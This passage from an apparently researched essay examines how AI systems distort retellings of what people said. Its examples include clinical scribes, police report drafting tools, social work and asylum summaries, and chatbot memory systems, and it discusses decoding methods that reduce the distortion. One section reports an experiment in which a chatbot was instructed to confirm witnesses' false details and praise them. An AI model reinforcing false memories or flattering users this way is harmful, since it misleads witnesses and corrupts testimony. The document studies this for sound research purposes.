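The products made different errors. All 53 findings of a missing diagnosis came from Scribe A's notes, but none of the invented dates or telephone examinations did. Distortion here therefore depended on the reteller, though not necessarily because the models learned from different text. Scribe A worked from transcripts while the others worked from audio, and each product has its own format and instructions. Fox and colleagues attribute the missing diagnoses to the format of Scribe A's notes.

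### The splint that the clinician took back

One error did not fit any category in the researchers' scheme. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately corrected this: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The patient was to have a wrist brace, but Scribe A recorded "Thumb spica applied". Scribe B made the same kind of error, and some of the notes contradicted their own treatment plans. All 11 findings come from this one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors.

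The note presents the splint, which the clinician was only planning, as already done. The same thing happened with the electrocardiogram, and it fits the usual form of a note. The note also keeps a treatment that the clinician had withdrawn. Mishearing can't explain this for Scribe A, which received a written transcript containing the word "not".

People often make such corrections when they speak, while a finished note normally contains only the final decision. A person who knows this would leave out the thumb splint and record the wrist brace. So a good schema for notes should have helped here, if the scribe had identified which decision was final. The simplest explanation is that it did not connect the correction to what it corrected. Models can combine the right parts of a text wrongly even when the text is in view, and this may be an error of that kind.

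But expectation could still have influenced which device the scribe kept. If clinicians use a thumb splint more often than a brace for this type of injury, a model might be more likely to record the splint. Researchers could test this by writing consultations in pairs. In one, the clinician names the usual device and then switches to an unusual one, and in the other the order is reversed. If the scribe keeps the first device in both, it has failed to follow the correction, but if it keeps the usual device in both, it is relying on what normally happens.

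The splint is a rare example of what a model does with unplanned speech, since most experiments on summaries use coherent written texts. The note makes the consultation look more orderly than it was, because a reader can't tell that the clinician changed course. But the scribe didn't add an invented reason or link, as a person rationalizing a story would.

### How much the count depends on the standard

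The 31.3 percent figure can be interpreted only alongside the rule for what counts as an error. To measure the rule's effect, Fox and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to review 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and only the instruction changed.

The strict instruction was to reject a candidate if it was a paraphrase, a normal convention, a justified clinical inference or clinically unimportant, or if the model was uncertain. The lenient instruction was to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before signing the note, even if it was minor or arguable.

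| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of candidate errors upheld from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did. Neither 28 nor 97 percent is the true rate, because a misplaced sentence is an error to an editor but may not be one to a doctor who needs to know whether the patient is safe. The lenient reviewer upheld 88.5 percent of the candidate errors for text under the wrong heading, while the strict panel upheld 4.3 percent.

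The strict standard probably also hides some of the errors that make a note more typical, because a panel told to excuse normal conventions and justified inferences will excuse many changes that follow a schema. The panel upheld only 4.5 percent of the candidate errors in which a plan or possibility had become definite, compared with 32.2 percent of those involving a wrong dose or measurement. Fox and colleagues point out that doses are easier to check, which must be part of the reason, but the table of error groups may still understate how often scribes turn plans into facts.

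Vachhani and colleagues, who work for a company that makes clinical documentation software, reviewed one set of notes under two rules. The rate of flagged content was 35.2 percent when they required direct support in the conversation, and 9.1 percent when they also accepted clinically reasonable inferences. So about three quarters of the content flagged under the stricter rule was plausible to a clinician, as we would expect if the software fills gaps with plausible details. The comparison doesn't show whether the inferences were true, and a company has an interest in a rule that lowers its error rate.

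Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest as well, because their employer, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI. They used none of its products in the study and published their prompts and all 618 findings, but not the notes.

### Do scribes mostly leave things out?

Omissions made up 23 percent of the errors in Fox and colleagues' study, but a larger share in earlier audits. According to Fox and colleagues, the share was 54 percent for one product and 83 percent for another when Biro and colleagues tested them in 2025. It was 76 percent in Anderson and colleagues' test of five products with simulated visits, and 86 percent when Kernberg and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts.

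The difference may come largely from how errors were counted. Fox and colleagues' panel upheld 6.1 percent of the possible omissions it reviewed but 24.6 percent of the possible fabrications. The panel also didn't count a fact as missing if the fact appeared anywhere in the note, even in a section where a reader wouldn't look for it. This rule accounted for 10 of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined. When they instead counted notes with at least one omission, the rate was 15.4 percent, close to the 18 percent that Taylor and colleagues found when physicians checked their own AI-drafted notes.

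*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) counted sentences instead of notes. The researchers used GPT-4 to write notes under 18 combinations of prompts and settings, and doctors checked the results. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47 percent of 12,999 note sentences, and omissions in 3.45 percent of the transcript sentences. The transcripts contained 49,590 sentences, according to TORTUS, the scribe company where the researchers worked, so there were roughly 190 hallucinated sentences and 1,700 omitted ones, or about nine omissions for every hallucination.

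A rate of 1.47 percent sounds much lower than one note in three, but the two could describe equally accurate notes. Suppose a note has 20 sentences, each with a 1.47 percent chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others. The share of notes with at least one is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ = 0.26

So about a quarter of the notes would contain a hallucination, or fewer if hallucinations cluster in the same notes. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of such summaries. Much of that range could come from studies using different units and standards.

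If most scribe errors are omissions, they look more like shortening than like Bartlett's rationalization. A note is much shorter than a conversation, so it has to leave out most of what people say, and a reviewer has to decide which omissions matter. To tell shortening from rationalization, we need to know whether scribes leave out unusual details more often than ordinary ones. The audits report how much information was missing and sometimes what kind, but not how typical it was for such a patient. The missing allergies and diagnoses suggest that scribes omit even the most standard items.

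### Are doctors' own notes more accurate?

Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so their study can't show whether scribes make records worse. They describe two studies that had such notes. In one, by a scribe company, raters found hallucinations in 31 percent of the company's AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits. The raters answered a single yes-or-no question, which may have affected the result for physicians as much as the notes themselves did.

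In the other study, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave five standardized primary care cases to eleven AI scribes and eighteen people. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes people had written, scored the people's notes higher on every aspect of quality. This is stronger evidence because no scribe company compared its own product, but the scores measure overall quality, not the number or direction of errors.

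Doctors who use scribes have a more favorable view. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025, found 141 users. Of these, 55 percent considered the scribe's notes better than standard ones, although 32 percent said that errors occurred often or always. Both findings can be true if a scribe's note is more complete than a hurried doctor's but contains mistakes the doctor wouldn't have made. Doctors who dislike the software have probably stopped using it, which would raise the average opinion among users.

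Medical records contained mistakes before scribes became common. In an earlier survey for the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, one in four adults had noticed errors in their records (Pharmacy Business, *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*). Some records were missing diagnoses or medicines, omissions that also appear in the scribe audits.

The most useful study for the comparison with Bartlett would have doctors write up the same consultations some hours later, from memory rather than from the transcript a scribe has. If the doctors also wrongly recorded tests and examinations as done, the cause might be the form of a clinical note, which people and models both learn. If only the scribes made these errors, the form alone could not explain them.

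### What patients notice

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) collected 44 accounts from members of the public. One patient, who also worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it and called it a typo. A patient with a communication disability read notes that did not match what they had meant to say. Another patient thought a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

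These accounts can't show how common errors are, because people chose to send them in. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. It commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, in which 69 percent said they would feel more comfortable with a scribe if the professional clearly committed to checking its accuracy.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), a press report of 31 August, describes further cases from the watchdog. In one, a patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the covering of the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", which left the patient with a diagnosis. "Null" is an unusual way to say "no", which may be why the scribe lost it. In another case, the scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed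 nor discussed. A third summary left out an instruction to ask for a repeat prescription for migraine.

The Prozac error resembles the counseling that never took place, since notes often include instructions to continue a medicine. The missing prescription is an omission. Patients can notice either kind of error, but they are more likely to recognize a drug they have never taken than to remember every instruction that should be in the record.

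### How the UK regulates scribes

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which products count as medical devices. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, bases the decision on a product's intended purpose. A scribe is not a medical device if it is only meant to transcribe or summarize a consultation for a clinician to review. The same applies to drafting letters and suggesting codes for conditions that someone named in the conversation. A scribe becomes a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval. Even software that only summarizes becomes a medical device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis.

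This rule assumes that a summary contains only what people discussed. An invented examination breaks that assumption, and a clinician could base a diagnosis on it. But the MHRA holds that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose, so a scribe that sometimes invents findings is still outside the rules for medical devices as long as its maker intends it only to summarize. The MHRA does call hallucination a well-known hazard in its guidance, and it expects manufacturers to reduce such risks through design before relying on warnings.

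The guidance dismayed doctors and patient advocates, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. They argue that it puts patients at risk and leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The argument for the MHRA's position is that a summary corrected by a clinician is an administrative document, much like a typed dictation. This relies on the clinician's check, and how well such checks work is a separate question.

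Other controls are weaker than device regulation. In January 2026, England's National Health Service published a list of 19 suppliers that had self-certified that they met its core requirements, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). By the end of August, 27 scribes were in use in England, according to Stanciuc.

The rules may still change. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. They include continuous monitoring of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. That recommendation would not cover scribes that only summarize unless the government also changed how it classifies them. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that England's health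 safety investigator has opened its own investigation of the technology.

The health service's guidance already requires organizations that adopt a scribe to ask the supplier for its rate of errors and omissions and to audit their own notes, according to Fox and colleagues. But the guidance does not specify how to count an error. Their experiment suggests that a supplier could honestly report errors in 28 percent of its notes or in 97 percent of the same notes, depending on how it counted errors.

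## Can a machine retelling stand as the record of what a person said?

A clinical note is good enough if it gets the patient's condition and treatment right. Police officers, courts and asylum officials also need a person's actual words, because they use them to decide whether to believe the account.

### Recordings and testimony

A tape recorder preserves a witness's words whatever anyone believes about them. If the witness says a man got out of a green car, the tape contains the word "green", even if the officer who made the recording knew the car was blue. An officer who tells a court that the witness said "green" is giving testimony. The officer vouches for the claim, may have misheard or lied, and can answer questions about it.

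Philosophers disagree about why we may believe what other people tell us. In a tradition that goes back to David Hume, listeners need evidence that such reports are usually true. Richard Moran argues that speakers do more than provide evidence, because they take responsibility for the truth of what they tell us. If tests showed that a model's summaries were usually right, we could rely on them as we rely on a thermometer, and that would meet Hume's requirement. Moran's account requires someone to take responsibility for the wording, which nobody does until a person signs the summary.

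The legal rule against hearsay has a similar basis. It generally prevents lawyers from using a statement made outside court as proof that the statement is true, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. In US federal courts, only a person can make a statement in this sense, so a machine's output is not hearsay in itself.

Suppose a summary reads, "The witness said that the car was green." A court may want to know whether the car was green and whether the witness said so. If an officer wrote the summary, a lawyer can question the witness about the car and the officer about the witness's words. If a model wrote it, there is no author to question. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a Florida lawyer's submission on a proposed court rule, argues that AI outputs "do not constitute testimony". This seems right, but a summary isn't a recording either, because the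 model chooses what to keep and rewords it. US courts sometimes treat an interpreter's translation as the speaker's own words, but a summarizer has to leave out most of what the speaker says, whereas an interpreter tries to convey all of it.

The usual solution is to have a person review and sign the text, which makes it their testimony. The signature's value depends on what the signer knows independently of the draft.

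### Is a summary better than an official's notes?

The best argument for using these summaries is that the alternative, an official's own write-up, is rarely complete. Officials take selective notes and may write them up hours later. Pairs of French students had lost or distorted most of the story "The War of the Ghosts" after fifteen minutes. A model can work from a transcript of the whole conversation, and its tenth report of a shift can be as detailed as its first.

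Some users say AI records include details that people forget or miss. A police sergeant in Heber City, Utah, said that AI drafts usually contained more detail than an officer would remember, according to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, by Joung, Nam and colleagues, describes a trial in which four South Korean social workers used an AI scribe for two weeks. They said it brought up information they had missed during interviews.

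The strongest objection to using a machine retelling as the record is that nobody chose the wording. If an officer writes that a suspect "lunged", a lawyer can ask why the officer didn't write "stepped", and the answer may reveal something about what the officer saw or the officer's prejudices. If a model wrote "lunged" and the officer left it in, the word reveals neither. The head of Utah's association of criminal defense lawyers told Park Record that police reports matter to the defense partly because they can show a writer's bias.

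Errors are also hard to spot when they read as smoothly as the rest of the text. A model can fill a gap with a fluent sentence, whereas a tired officer's notes may leave the gap obvious. In an earlier experiment, readers found some texts more credible after they had been retold a hundred times by language models.

A model's report could contain fewer errors than an officer's and still be worse evidence, because the cause of any particular error is harder to find. This matters less if the recording survives and somebody checks the report against it.

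### How police software drafts a report

Police departments in several US states have used AI to draft reports. In Michigan, a small but growing number did so in September 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

The best-known product is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. It transcribes the sound from an officer's camera, and a version of ChatGPT writes a report from the transcript, without the video. The draft has bracketed placeholders for details such as a suspect's appearance, and the officer has to fill in or delete each placeholder. After correcting the text, the officer signs an acknowledgment and copies the report into the department's system. A competitor, Code Four, uses both sound and video.

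In a July 2025 investigation, the digital-rights group EFF found that the original draft in Axon's Draft One disappears when the officer closes the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Axon told Ars Technica that the software follows existing practice, in which police keep only the final report (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*).

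EFF objects that an officer with a word processor writes every draft, whereas here a company's software writes the first one. This is a good objection, because without the original draft no one can tell which words came from the model. For example, a suspect may say "yeah" just to show that they are listening. If the final report records this as agreement with the officer, a court without the first draft can't tell whether the officer or the model interpreted it that way. EFF raises this as a possibility, not as a documented error.

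The body-camera recording may still show what the suspect said, but only if somebody listens to it. The law professor Andrew Ferguson points out in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that more than 95 percent of US criminal cases end in plea bargains. In many minor cases, the police report is the basis for the charge, pretrial detention and the plea, and nobody may ever check it.

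Companies could also distort reports to suit themselves. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, an American Civil Liberties Union article, Stanley (2026) warns that a company selling both report software and other police technology could train its model to leave out that technology or make it look good. Stanley describes an incentive to do this but doesn't claim that any company has done it. Such errors would favor the seller, regardless of what is typical of police reports.

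### What an officer signs

By October 2025, Utah and California had passed laws on AI-written police reports. Utah requires a notice that the report contains AI-generated content and a certification that the report's author has checked it for accuracy. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill from January 2026, proposed that departments also publish which of the software's safety settings they use.

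California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, and the draft does not count as an officer's statement. Every page must carry a notice that AI helped write the report, according to *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of the Los Angeles County sheriff's manual. Agencies must also record who used the AI and which footage it processed. As it worked in July 2025, Draft One could not meet the requirement to keep drafts.

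The standard statement that officers sign in Draft One, which departments can change or turn off, confirms that the report matches "my recollection of the reported events". California has officers verify that the facts are "true and correct". An officer who sincerely but wrongly remembers a threat could sign either statement, and neither requires the officer to compare the report with the recording.

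Some officials don't think a signature is enough. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, won't accept any police narrative written with AI. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, tried a Draft One setting that inserts obvious errors into each draft to make deputies read it carefully. The office considered the setting necessary, but it cut the time savings so much that the office stopped using the software after the trial.

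### The officer who turned into a frog

In a Utah police report from December 2025, a model did the opposite of rationalization. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that an AI program had described a Heber City officer turning into a frog. Sergeant Keel explained that the officer's body camera had picked up sound from *The Princess and the Frog*, a film playing in the background.

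The model reported an impossible event, whereas a schema for police reports might have led it to leave out the frog or turn the dialogue into a plausible threat. Expectation would have helped here, because the most ordinary explanation, that a film was on, was also the true one. The software apparently failed to separate the film from the people at the scene. The clinical scribe made a similar error when it recorded a splint the doctor had just withdrawn. In both cases the software kept the words but not their role in the conversation.

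In late October, before Heber City began its own trial, its police chief told the city council another version of the frog story, set in West Jordan, another Utah department. The chief had heard it from a relative who worked there. In this version, Park Record reported, the film was something "like, 'Harry Potter'", and a magic book also appeared and granted wishes. Either two police reports described an officer turning into a frog, or the story changed as people retold it. A frog fits *The Princess and the Frog* better than *Harry Potter*. Neither news outlet printed the police report, so readers know of this famous machine error only from human retellings.

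One absurd sentence can't show what such software usually does, because people notice and repeat absurd errors. If a film character had said "put the knife down", the software might have added a knife to the report, and newspapers would not have reported the error.

An older case from Australia is closer to what Bartlett described. In 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for a children's court about a child whose parents faced charges of sexual offences. The report stated that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes. Later it cited the same doll as a strength of the parents, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The state's information commissioner (OVIC) concluded in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) that this played down the danger to the child.

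Toys usually count in parents' favor, so the error made an alarming detail more like what such a report typically contains. But an article in the AI Incident Database shows that the alarming version was also still in the report, so the model had not simply replaced it. The error may also have come partly from what the worker typed. If the worker asked about the parents' strengths and mentioned only a doll, "age-appropriate toys" would be a reasonable phrase. A legal officer noticed the problems before a later hearing, and the report did not change the outcome.

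### Social workers' records

Social workers in Britain increasingly use AI to transcribe and summarize meetings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization that studies the effects of AI on society, published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the findings in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

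Most of those interviewed said the tools saved time, and some could keep normal working hours for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. A senior manager from Dumfries and Galloway, in Scotland, said at the webinar that records had become more detailed and accurate. This matters to people who grow up in care, since they may later read their files to learn about their childhood.

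But even enthusiastic users had found errors. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one tool wrote that a client had suicidal thoughts, though the social worker said the client had "at no point" discussed them. The social worker deleted the passage before it reached the official record. Records of risk often mention suicidal thoughts, but many would note that the client had none. The scribe that invented an allergy to aspirin had similarly given an alarming answer on a topic the record was expected to cover.

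Other errors concerned what to include. Some documents mentioned the weather or somebody's pets when the important fact was that a child's parents were having distressing arguments. One social worker spent a lot of time correcting the "horrific" language that a tool used about children. Bruff suggests that models reproduce the language of their training text, which may not follow good practice in social work. That would be a kind of conventionalization, although it affects a record's tone more than its facts.

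Some social workers checked every line of the drafts against their memory of the conversation and saved no time, while others spent about two minutes looking for obvious mistakes. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but several worried about their colleagues'. The interviews can't measure how often errors occur, and councils have mostly measured time saved rather than accuracy.

The public also seems to care whether somebody checks an AI summary. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026), English carers read about a care assessment in which a social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of checking. Their opinion of the whole process was much lower when the description didn't mention a check. When it did, they rated the process higher than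 handwritten notes on some measures, including transparency, but lower on privacy and on treating the client as a person. These ratings measure whether people would accept such a record, not whether it would be accurate.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarize asylum interview transcripts, which can be more than 50 pages long. In pilots in 2024, officials with a summary took 23 minutes less to review a transcript than those without one, or 32 percent less time, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

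Specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. A later review of a sample of decisions found no effect on their quality, but this result applies only to summaries that had passed the check. Only 26 officials answered a survey, and about six of them (23 percent) were not fully confident even in these checked summaries.

The tool went into regular use in April 2026. A member of parliament asked how the Home Office would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister, Norris (2026), answered in *Asylum* that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before deciding, and mentioned general quality checks and plans for ongoing evaluation and feedback. Norris did not say that specialists would continue to check each summary.

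In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing that calls for suspending the tool, Alsherif and Deen (2026) say that caseworkers don't have to check the tool's output against the original material. This can be true even if caseworkers read the whole transcript, because they may not compare it with the summary line by line. The summaries in the pilot gave no references to the transcript, which made comparison harder. Alsherif and Deen also say that applicants don't know that the Home Office uses AI in their cases and can't see or correct the summaries.

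Distortion toward the typical could do particular harm in asylum cases, because officials often judge a claim partly by whether the account is specific and consistent. A summary that drops an odd detail, such as why a guard let somebody go, can make a real experience sound like a stock story. The same distortion could also help an applicant by hiding a contradiction, but the official would then be judging an account the applicant never gave. The Home Office evaluation did not examine whether the 9 percent of summaries that were faulty had made the accounts more typical.

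### What chatbots note down about their users

A chatbot can also keep a record of what a person said. It may use a memory system that picks out facts about the user, stores them as short notes, and adds relevant notes to the context window in later conversations. A mistaken note can influence many later answers, and the user may never see it.

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested several such systems on long conversations with 20 simulated users. The researchers knew which facts each system should record, and GPT-4o scored the notes. The table gives results for the shorter of the two sets of conversations.

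| Memory system | Facts recorded | Accuracy of notes | False details ignored | Changes recorded correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 57% | 26% | 53% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 81% | 5% | 35% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 45% | 62% | 67% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 52% | 16% | 54% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | not measured | 47% | 55% |

The low accuracy scores cover every note a system made. Notes that matched a fact on the researchers' list scored between 86 and 92 percent, so most of the inaccuracy was in the other notes. For important facts, omission was a larger problem than inaccuracy, except in MemOS.

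The false details were things the chatbot said and the user never confirmed. In one example, the user's friend is called Joseph, but the chatbot mentions a supportive friend called Mark, and the system stores "Mark". MemOS stored 55 percent of such details. People often let a small mistake pass in conversation, and these systems sometimes treat their silence as agreement and record the chatbot's statement as the user's.

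The systems also often missed changes in facts about users. One user who had disliked parrots became fascinated by them, but the note listed parrots as a dislike. Most systems missed more than half of all changes, often because they had never recorded the original fact. Users can't correct these notes as witnesses can correct their testimony unless they know the notes exist.

These errors don't clearly make the facts more typical. "Mark" is no more expected than "Joseph", and the parrot note keeps an old fact rather than a common one. The study did not measure typicality, and its users were simulated, so real conversations might produce other errors. Adding irrelevant conversation cut the share of facts recorded from 43 to 3 percent for Mem0 but raised it from 74 to 82 percent for MemOS.

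During a long conversation, some chatbots and agents also replace the earlier part with a summary. *HaluMem* did not test this, and measurements of how accurately such summaries preserve a user's words are hard to find. The risk is similar, because the model can no longer check the summary against the original. According to *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), agents tend to treat their stored memories as correct without checking them, and merging several memories can produce contradictions.

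### Proposed rules for courts

US federal courts have considered a rule for machine-generated evidence. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes the proposed Rule 707, which would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert witness. If the evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person, it would have to meet the standards for experts in Rule 702, which include sufficient facts and a reliable method that was reliably applied.

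The rule would probably not cover an ordinary summary of what someone said, because repeating a person's words takes no special expertise. It might apply if a model concluded from a recording that the speaker was drunk. It would not cover an error like "lunged" for "stepped".

The rule will not take effect soon. Critics called the draft too broad or premature, and in June 2026 the committee responsible for federal court rules sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Lexvisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) reported that a meeting with technical experts was due in October. Even before the June decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would take more than three years for any version to take effect.

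Rules of evidence also give only limited protection against errors in police reports. The federal hearsay rules generally prevent prosecutors from using a police report itself against a defendant at trial. The officer testifies instead, but may reread the report first to refresh a faded memory. The officer could then repeat a mistake from the draft in court as something they remember.

### When the interviewer changes the witness's memory

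An AI interviewer creates a separate danger because it can change the person's own account. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, about two and a half minutes long, then randomly assigned them to four groups.

A control group went straight to the memory test. Another group first answered 25 yes-or-no questions in an online survey, five of them misleading. One of these asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, and a fourth from a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. If a participant said yes to the camera question, the second chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the camera had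 probably filmed the car, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

All four groups then answered 25 questions about the video, and did so again a week later. The table shows the percentage of the five possible false memories that participants reported.

| Group | Immediately | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
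| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who talked to the responsive chatbot initially reported more than three times as many false memories as the control group. A week later, they reported less than twice as many, because the control group's memories had worsened. The chatbot group was also about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group at first, and was still more confident a week later.

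The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the chat format alone probably wasn't the main cause. The confirmation seems to have mattered more. But the researchers had told the chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce their answers, and the experiment had no human interviewer who did the same. It therefore shows that an interviewer who confirms false details is dangerous, and that a language model can act this way. It doesn't show that language models mislead witnesses more than people do, or how often a chatbot with careful instructions would mislead them.

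A recording doesn't protect against this kind of error. If the witness later tells an officer about a car, the tape will preserve the false statement, and a faithful summary will repeat it.

An AI draft might affect an officer's memory in a similar way. The Utah defense lawyer warned that officers could end up testifying to what the software wrote rather than what they saw. Chan and colleagues did not test this, since their participants answered questions rather than edited reports. But the risk is serious for a signature that relies on the officer's recollection, because reading the draft could change the memory the officer uses to check it.

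### Whose accounts are most exposed?

If models make accounts more typical, people with unusual experiences are most at risk of being misrepresented. People whose speech is hard to transcribe are also at risk, because a summarizer has to infer more from a poor transcript. An asylum seeker may belong to both groups.

Researchers have measured some differences between groups. Whisper invented more text when transcribing speakers with aphasia, and BART gave wrong nationalities to people with Asian names. In summaries of care notes, Google's model Gemma played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025).

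Of these results, only the BART one clearly shows a retelling shifting toward what the model's training made likely, and it involved Wikipedia biographies rather than testimony. Differences in how care summaries describe men and women might come from a stereotype, but playing down a person's problem doesn't necessarily make their account more typical.

Evidence from the tools that police and asylum officials use is weaker. Axon says its studies of Draft One found no statistically significant differences between races in completeness, consistency or the severity of the words used. The company promised a fuller report in 2024, but the Park Record could not find one in late 2025. For the most common nationality, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes between cases with and without summaries, but its pilot was too small to test for differences across all groups.

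No one seems to have measured whether drift toward the typical affects some people's testimony more than others'. Researchers could usefully start with the summaries that the Home Office specialists rejected. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the department knows which nationalities, languages or kinds of case those summaries came from. Comparing them with the transcripts would also show whether the details they left out or got wrong were the unusual ones.

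## Which safeguards keep a retelling faithful?

The Home Office specialists rejected faulty asylum summaries after the model had written them. Other safeguards change how a model chooses its words as it writes, or keep the source so that people can later check the retelling against it.

### Subtracting what the model expects

If a model's expectations pull a retelling away from its source, one remedy is to measure those expectations and subtract them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call their version context-aware decoding. At each step, the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the source in view and once with only the prompt and the text written so far. The method combines the two scores, called logits:

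adjusted score = (1 + α) × logit(y | source, prompt) − α × logit(y | prompt)

Here y is a possible next word, and α controls the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the model writes as usual. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for sources that contradict what a model learned in training.

Suppose a model retelling "The War of the Ghosts" has to choose between "canoe", the word in the tale, and "boat". With invented scores and α = 0.5, the calculation looks like this:

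| Word | Score with source | Score without source | Adjusted score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 | 55% | 23% |
| canoe | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 2.7 | 45% | 77% |

"Boat" loses because most of its score came from what the model would have written without reading the tale.

The method worked well on the models of 2023. It raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's news summaries on an automatic measure of factual accuracy from 76.8 to 87.8. Without the method, the model's summary of an article on the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally called him Pat and gave his age as 82. Neither detail appears in the text the researchers printed. Obituaries usually give a first name and an age, so this looks like gap-filling. With the method, the summary instead named two television series from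 the article. The benefit was smaller for FLAN-T5, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The score for its largest version rose from 90.4 to 93.1.

However, the subtraction also penalizes correct expectations. Suppose the source uses "boat" at this point but mentions a canoe elsewhere, so the scores with the source are 2.0 for "boat" and 1.2 for "canoe". The adjusted scores are then 1.5 and 1.8, and the model will probably write the wrong word. The correction can therefore make an ordinary account stranger, the reverse of what Bartlett's participants did.

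Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) later measured this drawback in *Accept or Repair*, testing six models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions about short passages. Context-aware decoding raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1 when the passages contradicted what the models had learned, but lowered it from 74.7 to 72.6 when the passages agreed with it. By these figures, the method helps overall only if more than about a fifth of the passages contradict the model, and most real documents probably contradict it less often than that.

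*Accept or Repair* applies the correction only where it seems necessary. It keeps the model's ordinary answer if the words of that answer occur in the passage, and otherwise tries again with contrasting predictions. This raised scores by 12.5 points on contradictory passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones. But the check suits short answers better than summaries. A summary that moved the 40 percent overrun from a parks project to the libraries would still pass, because the figure occurs in the article.

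*AdaCAD* (2024) instead strengthens the correction when the model's predictions with and without the source differ more. In summaries by Llama 3 70B, this raised a faithfulness score by 14.6 points on topics marginal to the document. Plain context-aware decoding achieved most of that gain. A document contains less information about its marginal topics, so what the model learned in training may influence the summary most there.

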